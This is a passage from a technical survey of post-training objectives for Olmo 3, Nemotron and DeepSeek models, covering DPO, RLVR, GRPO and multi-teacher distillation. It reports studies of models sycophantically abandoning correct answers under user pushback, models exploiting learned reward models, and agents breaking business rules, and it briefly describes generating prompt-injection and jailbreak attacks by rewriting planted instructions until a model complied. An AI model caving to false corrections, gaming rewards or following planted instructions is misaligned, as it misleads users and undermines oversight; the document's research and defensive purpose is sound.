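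The team trained with several learning rates, compared the results, and then averaged the weights of two checkpoints to get the final SFT model. It trained both checkpoints on the SFT loss, but chose the proportions for averaging them by judging which merged model was best.

### Learning from the gap between two answers

By this point Olmo had little left to gain from imitation. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT of a 7B development model on answers from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and its score dropped on all ten. They also paired each Qwen3 32B answer, as the preferred response, with a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Training the model with DPO on these pairs instead raised its average to 72.9, though scores still fell on three benchmarks, including instruction following, which dropped from 79.7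 to 75.2.

This approach, called delta learning, always labels the large model's answer as the better one, without comparing the two answers. Some pairs must therefore be mislabeled, because the small model was right and the large one was wrong. The checklist entry for reward source should be the names of the two models.

Why should contrast help where imitation hurts? Suppose the strong model writes answer $y$ with probability $p_C(y\mid x)$ and the weak one with probability $p_R(y\mid x)$. Given one answer from each, the odds that $y_1$ came from the strong model are

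$$\frac{p_C(y_1\mid x)\,p_R(y_2\mid x)}{p_R(y_1\mid x)\,p_C(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The preference loss converts a gap between rewards into exactly such odds. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore $\ln\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy under plain DPO gives

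$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

SFT on the preferred answers trains Olmo to imitate Qwen3 32B, even where Olmo's earlier training data was better. DPO instead starts from Olmo's existing behavior and makes it more likely to do whatever Qwen3 32B does more often than the weaker model.

The formula also shows why it matters when training stops. If the strong model is three times as likely as the weak one to give an answer, the optimum multiplies that answer's weight by 3 when $\beta=1$ and by about 59,000 when $\beta=0.1$. In Ettinger and colleagues' trials, scores for chat quality and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while a math score was still rising, so the team tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate. A reader would need the number of pairs, as well as the loss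 and $\beta$, to know how far the model had moved.

For Instruct, the team also had GPT-4.1 score answers from a pool of models. The judge and models were newer than those used for OLMo 2, but at first they brought no gain. The average over nine benchmarks was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. Most of the models were now so good that the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised the average to 57.4, and combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4. The team also limited the length difference within chat pairs to 100 tokens, since both the judge and the delta-learning method tended to favor long answers.

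A comparison on the 7B Think model shows what the stages contributed. Each row comes from a single evaluation run, so differences of about one point mean little.

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | Instruction following (IFEval) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 82.8 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
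| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 82.3 | 73.4 | 73.2 |

Adding RLVR after DPO raised the average benchmark score by 1.4 points. Almost half of that gain came from instruction following, while scores on both coding benchmarks and AIME 2024 fell slightly. A developer judging by the average would accept these declines, and Ai2 kept all three stages.

### The reinforcement-learning objective, term by term

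Ettinger and colleagues write that RLVR is at its core a way to maximize expected reward. That is about as direct a statement of a risk-neutral objective as a technical report offers. With the symbols lightly adapted, the formula they give is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i,t}\min(w_{i,t},C)\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big),$$

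$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{vLLM}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=R(x,y_i)-\mu .$$

Here $N$ is the total number of tokens in the $G$ answers to a prompt, and $\rho_{i,t}$ and $\mu$ mean the same as in GRPO.

The advantage $A_i$ subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so in the idealized case the updates follow the gradient of the unweighted average success rate. Ettinger and colleagues give the same reason for leaving out the division as the Dr. GRPO paper.

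The clipping range is wider at the top than at the bottom, an idea from DAPO. If the lower and upper limits were 0.2 and 0.3, for instance, training could raise the probability of a token in a good answer from 1% to 1.3% before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further. With an upper limit of 0.2, that would happen at 1.2%. The wider range lets the probability of rare but useful tokens increase more. An appendix lists the settings for each run.

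The weight $w_{i,t}$ corrects for a mismatch between vLLM, which generates the answers quickly, and the separate program that computes the updates. Even with the same model weights, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If vLLM gave a token 20% and the training program gives it 25%, the token counts 1.25 times as much. This makes the sample behave more as if the training program had generated it. The ratio of the two probabilities can be very large for a rare token, so the cap $C$ limits how much one token can count. This technique is called truncated importance sampling.

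The objective has no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues report that leaving it out allowed larger changes to the policy without making training unstable or leading the model to exploit the reward. The only remaining limits in the formula are the clipping range and the cap. The clipping range limits each update but not the total change in the policy, which depends mainly on the number of steps.

The factor in front averages over tokens rather than over answers, which removes GRPO's length bias within a group. Ettinger and colleagues write that they divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, but their formula divides by the number in one prompt's group of answers. The difference matters if, for example, answers average 1,000 tokens on one prompt and 10,000 on another. With the batch total, an equal improvement in success rate counts equally on both prompts, but with each group's own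 total, it counts ten times as much on the first. Readers can check which version ran in the training code, which Ai2 has released.

### Rewards and prompts

The formula is the same for mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, but the reward $R$ is different in each.

| Domain | Reward | Prompts for Think | Prompts for Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer, otherwise 0 | 30,186 | 64,000 |
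| Code | The share of tests passed, or 1 only if all tests pass (the team tried both) | 23,110 | 20,000 |
| Instruction following | 1 if the answer meets every constraint in the prompt, otherwise 0 | 30,186 | 38,000 |
| General chat | A judge's score between 0 and 1, with or without a reference answer | 21,387 | 49,950 |
| **Total** | | **104,869** | **171,950** |

Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, scores the chat responses. For about a fifth of Think's prompts, the "average reward" is therefore an average of scores from another developer's model.

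All the rewards range from 0 to 1, but they don't affect training equally. If half of a group's mathematics answers are correct, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the judge gives half of a group's chat answers 0.7 and the other half 0.8, the advantages are only +0.05 and −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation would have made the advantages the same size in both groups. Without that step, chat can have much less influence on each update than mathematics, even with roughly equal numbers of prompts.

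The rewards for instruction following and code also bear on the claim that developers use no worst-case objectives. A prompt can contain up to five constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. An answer that meets four of the five gets a reward of zero, so the reward equals the lowest of the five individual results. The code reward works the same way, since every test must pass. If a model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, its average reward is 0.59. It would be 0.90 if the reward were the share of constraints met. Olmo's objective is an average over prompts of a minimum within each prompt, though the formula alone doesn't show the minimum. The team probably just meant to define a correct answer, and nothing suggests that it was thinking about risk.

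Prompt selection shifts the average towards harder problems. Before training the 7B Think model, the team had its starting checkpoint answer each prompt eight times and removed prompts with six or more correct answers (a pass rate above 62.5%). This filter almost always keeps a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time. It keeps a prompt that the model solves half the time in 86% of cases, and one that it solves 90% of the time in only 4%.

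The team also removed some of the prompts that the model found hard. It halved the number of prompts from eight kinds of mathematics problem that the model especially struggled with. Among chat prompts taken from the Tülu 3 data, it dropped those on which a test model's answers had almost nothing in common with the reference, because many of these prompts were faulty or too difficult.

Prompt selection also differed between models that share the formula. Instruct training used easier math and code problems and no difficulty filter. The 32B Think model reused the prompts filtered for the 7B model because the team lacked the time and compute to filter again. During training, the software replaced prompts that gave no signal, much as DAPO does, but it could not restore those already filtered out as too easy for the 7B model.

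Ettinger and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean a better model. Training on instruction-following prompts alone raised the score on IFEval but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Training on the full mixture kept both scores high. Single-domain runs reached higher reward in their own domain than the mixed run, but the mixed run did as well or better on the benchmarks. Each update was meant to raise average reward, but the team used a different criterion to choose between runs.

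### What full release leaves open

The Olmo 3 report presents the formula above as the final objective, but the team trained Olmo 3 Think 7B with an earlier version of its software that lacked truncated importance sampling, so $w_{i,t}$ was effectively 1 for every token. Anyone trying to reproduce the released 7B weights would need to make the same change to the formula. The original run took about 15 days. A later repeat with the newer software took 6 days and reached similar performance, which suggests that the missing term made little difference to the scores.

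The newer software also departs from the formula by updating the generating program's weights while answers are still being written, which speeds up generation by as much as four times. Think's answers average more than 10,000 tokens, so the beginning of an answer can come from an older policy than the end, even though the formula has a single $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the whole answer.

Checkpoint selection is the least reproducible part of the recipe. At each stage the team used benchmark scores to find good candidates, then asked them informal questions, which it calls "vibe tests". For Instruct, it carried two DPO checkpoints forward into reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. It then ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score, broke ties by giving more weight to benchmarks that do not reward long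 answers, and used the vibe test to look for bad behavior that the benchmarks might miss. In another case, two limits on answer length produced nearly the same benchmark scores, and the team chose between them based on undesirable behavior it had noticed in an internal demo.

This human step matters for the claim about risk because a tester who rejects a checkpoint over one alarming answer gives a bad outcome extra weight. Ettinger and colleagues don't say how often this happened or how bad an answer had to be, so readers can't tell how cautious the procedure was.

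The number of reinforcement learning steps depended partly on the available compute. Ai2 first released the 32B Think model after 750 steps. It then continued the same run, with the same published objective, to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The model's score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 on IFEval and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, an instruction-following test that the team had not used during development. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of compute.

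The full release also does not explain why the team chose each setting. Reinforcement-learning runs were too long and expensive for the team to test every combination of data and algorithm. It tried changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics, tested individual datasets on an intermediate SFT checkpoint, and ran the whole mixture only occasionally. It then used the 7B mixture for the 32B model. For DPO, it chose the prompt mixtures that did best in experiments without long reasoning and reused them for Think. Olmo 3's lack of a KL penalty is therefore only limited evidence that the penalty would have been useless on chat or code.

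### Tracing a fault to its stage

Ai2 releases a checkpoint after every stage, so outsiders can find out which stage a behavior came from. Blank and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study got right at first. After each answer they objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

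Olmo 3 Instruct 7B gave way in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on parts of the data. Delta-learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while pairs scored by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the original increase. When they swapped the labels so that Qwen3 0.6B's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

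This is expected from the formula for the DPO optimum. On the same test, Qwen3 32B gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and delta learning trains the student to do more of whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers and found that the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the student's rate. A perfect fit would be surprising, because the formula applies to the probabilities of whole answers and training stops well short of the optimum.

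Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, none of which shows a model giving in to a false correction. A language-model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by an attribution method barely changed the result, and about 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to produce the full effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

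Replacing DPO with any of six other losses that contrast a preferred answer with a rejected one did not help either, since each produced at least as much sycophancy. SFT on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used answers a judge had selected from a large pool of models, slightly lowered the rate of sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the Tülu 3 answers with the two Qwen3 models, DPO more than doubled the rate. The reward source mattered more than any other item on the checklist.

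The study covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation, in which the instructions required a short, decisive answer and left no room to express doubt. It includes only OLMo and Tülu models because few other developers publish the checkpoints and data needed for this kind of study.

A worst-case objective, which maximizes the lowest benchmark score instead of the average, would also have missed this fault. The team compared preference data by average score on nine benchmarks, none of which measures whether a model stands by a correct answer.

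### Rerunning the recipe

Outsiders can also repeat an open recipe with one thing changed. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* to study how well one can tell whether a model has trained on a particular document. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before SFT, using Ai2's data order, and replaced about 0.2% of the text segments with documents of their choice. They used a coin flip to decide which document to insert from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared the resulting model with Ai2's released model, which had trained on the same data apart from the replaced segments.

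They then put both models through Ai2's official post-training, with the same data, order and seeds. This consisted of SFT, DPO, a round of RLVR on mathematics and instruction following, and a second round on mathematics alone. Training on a document had made its text slightly more likely under the model, and 89% of that average effect remained at the end, so post-training erased little here of what the model had retained from individual documents. The result comes from a single small model, and the researchers added the post-training comparison after fixing their original plan.

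Ai2's released OLMo 2 1B Instruct is the checkpoint from step 2,000 of the second RLVR round. In their rerun, Banaei and colleagues evaluated their own models at that step and at the end of the round. With the same materials, a researcher could replace the average-case objective in the RLVR stage with a worst-case one, keep everything else the same, and measure what changes.

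## Nemotron: equations, code and part of the data

NVIDIA releases the weights, training code and many of the datasets for its Nemotron models, but not a checkpoint from every stage. It changed its post-training objective several times in less than a year, so a description of one Nemotron model doesn't reliably describe the next.

Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, introduced a reward-aware preference loss. DPO trains only on which of two answers is better. The reward-aware loss trains the policy to match the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers, so the policy only slightly favors an answer that is barely better.

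| Model | Date of report | Main training after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | GRPO on many tasks at once, then RLHF |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | GRPO in successive stages, plus distillation from several teachers |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | GRPO on many tasks at once, a software-engineering stage, then RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | GRPO on many tasks at once, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers |
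| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | GRPO and RLHF together, then two stages of distillation with different teachers |

### Many environments in one batch

Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active for each token. Its SFT had two stages with different losses. The first stage averaged the loss over all output tokens in a batch, which gives long answers more weight. NVIDIA had found that a single SFT stage made the model worse at tasks with a long input and a short answer, so it added a second stage that averaged the loss within each conversation, then across conversations.

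NVIDIA then trained Super with reinforcement learning on 21 environments at once, an approach it carried over from Nano. An environment is a set of tasks together with the program or model that scores the answers. The environments included mathematics, code, safety, chat, puzzles and tool use. NVIDIA mixed them because training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks.

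Each prompt belongs to one environment, which scores all 16 answers to it. Rewards from different environments are therefore never added together. The environments are combined only in the batch of 256 prompts used for each update, so an environment's weight depends on its share of the prompts. NVIDIA lists the environments but not their shares. It does report that 2% of prompts at first, and later 1%, asked for low-effort reasoning. The reward for these prompts also depended on the answer's length.

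Generation ran up to one model version behind training, and the weights could change in the middle of an answer. To limit the harm from this mismatch, NVIDIA compared the probability the training program gave each token with the probability it had when the model generated it. If the ratio was too far from 1, NVIDIA left the token out of the update. Olmo 3 instead capped large ratios, so those tokens still contributed to the update.

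Software engineering had its own stage because each attempt takes much longer than answering a mathematics question. In this stage, the model tries to fix a real bug in a code repository, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass. A separate stage has no mixture weight, so its influence depends on how long it runs and how much of its effect later training undoes.

Super's last reinforcement-learning stage was RLHF with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA had also used this reward model in the main stage. For many agentic tasks, it used a different reward, in a method called PivotRL. PivotRL takes an expert model's recorded solutions, finds the turns where the policy is unsure what to do, and rewards actions similar to the expert's. It therefore optimizes for similarity to the expert, which may or may not correspond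 to success at the task.

NVIDIA describes Super's algorithm without giving a formula for the loss. It names GRPO and ratio masking, but does not mention a KL coefficient or say whether the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. That division would affect how strongly each of the 21 environments influences an update, as it would have for Olmo 3's mathematics and chat rewards.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 specifies these details for a smaller model. Its training is strictly on-policy, meaning that the model uses each batch of answers for one update and then generates a new batch. The probability ratio is therefore 1 when the program computes the gradient, so clipping never takes effect. The loss has no KL term, and the advantage includes division by the standard deviation. Apart from how the loss averages over tokens, this is close to the idealized case in which training does gradient ascent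 on $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$.

### Replacing rewards with teachers

The more environments a reinforcement learning run mixes, the fewer prompts each one supplies to every batch. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) cites this drawback as the reason for adding multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. After SFT and a round of reinforcement learning on all environments, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and used them as teachers.

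Write $q_i$ for the teacher in domain $i$, $D_i$ for that domain's prompts, and $c_t$ for the prompt plus the text before token $t$. With the notation lightly adapted, the objective is to maximize

$$J(\theta)=\sum_i \lambda_i\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \log q_i(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\Big].$$

A token's advantage is the difference between the log-probabilities that the domain's teacher and the student give it:

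$$A_t=\log q_i(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_{\text{prox}}(y_t\mid c_t),$$

where $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is a recent snapshot of the student. If the student gave a token 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With the figures reversed, it is −1.39.

This difference works as an advantage because of how the reverse KL changes with the student's parameters. For a fixed context $c$,

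$$\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid c)\log\frac{q(a\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid c)}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{q(a\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid c)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c)\Big],$$

since the remaining term, $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, is zero. One sampled token therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and the program does not need the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4 does use the full vocabulary. NVIDIA tried that too, and found that it did no better overall and worse on some agentic tests.

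NVIDIA's update does not quite follow the exact gradient of $J$. An early token affects every later context, so the exact gradient would credit it with all the later differences between teacher and student as well as its own. NVIDIA's advantage includes only the token's own difference. Suppose the student chooses a poor method in its first line and then disagrees with the teacher for 1,000 tokens. The exact gradient would attribute all of that disagreement to the first line, whereas NVIDIA's update penalizes the first line only if the teacher gave it a low probability given the text before it.

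The loss that the program actually maximizes adds PPO's clipping, a correction for stale samples and a mask like Super's. NVIDIA prints this loss in full but gives no values for the domain weights $\lambda_i$, the clipping range $\varepsilon$ or the bounds of the mask. It describes $\lambda_i$ as a sampling or loss weight, so it is unclear whether an important domain gets more prompts or a larger multiplier in the loss.

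When teacher and student had learned from different SFT data, the student's answers were unlike those the teacher was trained on, which made the teacher's guidance less useful. NVIDIA therefore began with a warm-up, a light round of SFT on the teachers' data. On BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, the student started at 31.0. Distillation raised its score to 33.0 without the warm-up and 44.4 with it, compared with 51.0 for the teacher. The comparison has no row for the warm-up alone, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the SFT itself.

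### What the teachers learned

The distillation formula contains no task reward, so any task rewards are in the training of the teachers, and some teachers were trained without any. NVIDIA trained Ultra's search teacher with SFT on recorded searches, and the student then learned to imitate that teacher. "Maximizes average reward" therefore does not describe how either model was trained in the search domain.

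Other teachers are relevant to the second half of the claim, that developers use no worst-case or risk-sensitive objectives. NVIDIA trained one of Ultra's teachers to resist prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions planted by an attacker. To make the training data, NVIDIA had one model keep rewriting the planted instruction until another model followed it, and kept only the attacks that worked. This search for bad cases resembles the inner minimum in a worst-case objective. However, the attacks targeted Nemotron 3 Nano rather than the teacher being trained, and a full worst-case method would keep searching as the trained model changed. NVIDIA built Super's jailbreak prompts similarly, by attacking an early SFT checkpoint.

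The chat teacher's training came closer to optimizing a changing objective. After each round of RLHF, NVIDIA tested the model on internal benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected data to address them. Repeating this shifts weight towards whatever the model currently does badly. NVIDIA does not disclose how large the shifts were or how it chose what to fix, so the procedure can't be classified as either average-case or robust.

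The factuality teacher shows how a reward can change a model's willingness to risk a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining to answer earns $b$. The model maximizes its expected reward by declining whenever its chance of being right is below $b$, so raising $b$ makes it more cautious without changing the loss. NVIDIA adjusted its reward for declining throughout training to balance accuracy against made-up answers, but did not publish the values. On a test of how often the model avoids making up an answer, Ultra's score rose from 46.3 before distillation to 78.7 after.

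NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the reward for one of Super's teachers in unusual detail. This video teacher answers multiple-choice questions and tracks objects. A correct answer keeps its full reward if the reasoning takes up to 1,024 tokens, then loses up to 5% as the length grows to 4,096. An answer with malformed reasoning tags gets an advantage of −5, whatever its reward. In a group of 16, dividing by the standard deviation can never produce an advantage below −3.87, so a formatting error weighs more than any wrong answer could, although people who worry about risk usually have other kinds of bad outcomes in mind.

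By contrast, the reward for the same model's alignment teacher is the mean of scores on several rubrics, so a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on another. Olmo 3's instruction-following reward does not allow this, because it requires an answer to meet every constraint.

### Prompt shares and a softened teacher

Nemotron 3.5 Super is the same size as Nemotron 3 Super but also handles images and video. The student and most of the teachers started from the same checkpoint, taken after 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Distillation then ran in two stages, and this time NVIDIA disclosed each teacher's share of the prompts.

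| Model supplying the probabilities | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic teacher | 35% | – |
| Reasoning teacher | 25% | – |
| Alignment teacher | 20% | 30% |
| Vision tool-use teacher | 15% | 20% |
| Vision reasoning teacher | – | 20% |
| Video teacher | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

The last row is the regularizer. On these prompts, the "teacher" is a frozen copy of the student from the start of the stage, so the advantage is zero until the student moves away from that copy, and then it pulls the student back. In stage 2, NVIDIA used this teacher for the agentic and reasoning prompts to protect what the model had learned in stage 1. No KL coefficient $\beta$ appears because this row keeps the model close to its starting point instead.

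These shares are percentages of prompts, but the printed update sums over tokens. If reasoning answers averaged 20,000 tokens and chat answers 2,000, the reasoning teacher's 25% of prompts would contribute 12.5 times as many terms to the sum as the alignment teacher's 20%.

As in Ultra's training, answers could come from a slightly older snapshot of the student. NVIDIA weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the newer snapshot to its probability under the older one, and ignores tokens whose weight falls outside the range 0.2 to 5. A token whose probability rose from 1% to 4% gets a weight of 4, while one that rose from 1% to 6% is ignored. NVIDIA acknowledges that ignoring tokens this way introduces some bias. It also attributes this part of the method to Ultra's recipe, which suggests that Ultra used the same bounds, although *Nemotron 3 Ultra* does not state them.

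In stage 2, NVIDIA also softened the teacher by replacing $q$ with the mixture $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)\bar\pi$, where $\bar\pi$ is the current student and $\alpha=0.2$. The advantage becomes

$$A_t=\log\Big(0.2\,\frac{q(y_t\mid c_t)}{\bar\pi(y_t\mid c_t)}+0.8\Big),$$

which can't fall below $\log 0.8$, or about −0.22.

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage, original teacher | Advantage, softened teacher |
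|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 10% | −1.39 | −0.16 |
| 40% | 0.01% | −8.29 | −0.22 |

Training with the softened teacher has the same optimum as training with the original, because the student can equal the mixture only if it already equals the teacher. But with the original teacher, a token the teacher would almost never produce has six times the penalty of one that is merely less likely, while the softened teacher makes the two penalties nearly equal. NVIDIA softened the teacher to keep training stable, and a designer who wanted to give the worst tokens extra weight would do the opposite.

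### Scores that rose and then fell

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. NVIDIA therefore used two stages, the first emphasizing domains that improve quickly and later regress, and the second emphasizing slower ones such as chat and vision. The report does not name the benchmarks that declined or give their scores during distillation.

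The results for Ultra are more specific, though they cover only the end of each round.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | After round 1 | After round 2 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

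Of the 11 benchmarks that NVIDIA lists, only LiveCodeBench rose in the first round and fell in the second. It fell by one point, and NVIDIA treats differences of that size as noise elsewhere in the report. The student scored higher than its teacher on Terminal Bench, although the loss does not reward exceeding the teacher. NVIDIA suggests that skills from the office-work teacher carried over.

NVIDIA mostly does not document how it decided when to stop training or which checkpoint to use for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Stage 1 ended after 30 steps, with no reason given. Stage 2 ended after 40 steps, when it had used each prompt once. The reasoning teacher had enough data for 100 updates, but NVIDIA took the checkpoint after 80 without explaining why. It chose the vision tool-use teacher by its scores on three benchmarks, two of which also appear in the final results for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

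Distillation also nearly eliminated a failure that the loss has no term for. On a simulated banking task, the model fell into endless reasoning loops in 153 of 776 attempts before distillation and in one afterwards. An average-case objective can therefore make a bad outcome much less frequent, so a safer model is not in itself evidence of a risk-sensitive objective.

### What the release settles

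The checklist has different gaps for each model. The table covers the main reinforcement-learning stage for Nemotron 3 Super and the distillation stages for the other two.

| Item | Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | GRPO by name, no formula | Formula, but no clipping range | Formula for the update |
| Reward source | Described by environment | Teachers described | Teachers described |
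| Reward and task weights | Missing | A symbol without values | Prompt shares given |
| Advantage normalization | Missing | None (difference of log-probabilities) | None, but softened in stage 2 |
| Regularizer | Missing | An earlier student as one teacher, share missing | Frozen student, 5% then 10% |
| Prompt selection | Drops prompts the SFT model always solves, then orders the rest by difficulty | Prompts grouped by domain | Prompts from the teachers' environments |
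| Checkpoint selection | Missing | End of round 2, no rule given | Step 30 without a reason, then one pass |

Even within the Nemotron 3.5 release, models were trained with two different objectives. The smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, had SFT and reinforcement learning but no distillation.

Two code libraries can fill some of the gaps. NeMo-RL runs the training updates, and NeMo-Gym contains environments and the checkers that turn answers into rewards. NVIDIA has released most of Super's training environments through NeMo-Gym, so readers can look up what a checker accepts instead of relying on a written description. NVIDIA also publishes its training recipes, and a configuration file from the actual run would have to specify the clipping range, the KL coefficient and the division by the standard deviation.

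Ultra's batch size is unclear without the configuration file. NVIDIA reports a global batch of 8,192, "with each sample generating 16 rollouts". That could mean 8,192 answers to 512 prompts, or 16 answers to each of 8,192 prompts. Super's batch of 4,096 consisted of 256 prompts with 16 answers each, which favors the first reading but doesn't confirm it.

Super's missing mixture weights may be recoverable from a dataset NVIDIA has published, Nemotron-RL-Super-Training-Blends. Counting its prompts by environment should give an estimate, though it would be wrong if the public version left prompts out or if training repeated some of them. Other data are less likely to be public. NVIDIA describes the vision tool-use teacher's questions as internal and one source of Ultra's science problems as proprietary, and it bought some of the hardest search tasks from data vendors.

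The most important gap is the specialist teachers, which are missing from NVIDIA's lists of checkpoints for both Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super. The Ultra list includes the base model, the final model and the generative reward model. The Super list includes the base and final models and some small models that speed up generation. The advantage of every token depends on a teacher's probability, so outsiders have the formula but cannot compute the loss for a single answer. They also cannot test which teacher a fault came from, whereas researchers were able to run this kind of test on the training stages of Olmo 3.

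Open weights let other companies add their own objectives. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes five further training runs by Surge AI, a data vendor. The runs used mean-centered rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, and they had no KL penalty. Surge made these choices, so they are not evidence of what NVIDIA chose.

Two of the runs suggest that average reward may not show how often a model breaks rules. One trained the model on questions about documents, and the other on office tasks in which making a forbidden change cut the reward to zero or below. The pass rate on AutomationBench, a test of work with business software, rose by 8.0 percentage points after the document training and by 12.7 points after the office training. The share of tasks in which the model broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0% after the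 document training but fell from 37.3% to 32.5% after the office training. The runs also differed in their tasks and tools, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference in rule-breaking.

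## DeepSeek: published equations with missing settings

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases the weights of its leading models and publishes its training formulas, but it has not published training recipes like NVIDIA's, where a reader could look up a missing number. Its later reports often name a method and refer to an earlier paper for the details. To work out the objective of DeepSeek-V4, the model series released in April 2026, a reader therefore has to start with papers from 2024.

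### One formula and five rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO in the form given earlier, with both divisions and a KL penalty inside the loss. To train its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

In January 2025 DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two resulting models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no SFT. It trained R1 in four stages: SFT on a few thousand long solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a second SFT that restarted from the base model, and a final round of reinforcement learning on prompts of every kind.

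| Reward | What earns it | Where DeepSeek used it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, otherwise 0 | R1-Zero and R1 |
| Format | Putting the reasoning between the required tags | R1-Zero and R1 |
| Language consistency | The share of words in the target language | R1 |
| Helpfulness | A score from a reward model | R1, general prompts |
| Safety | A score from a second reward model | R1, safety prompts |

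DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to train R1-Zero because it had found that a policy can learn to exploit them during long runs. For R1, it summed the rewards that applied to each prompt without weighting them.

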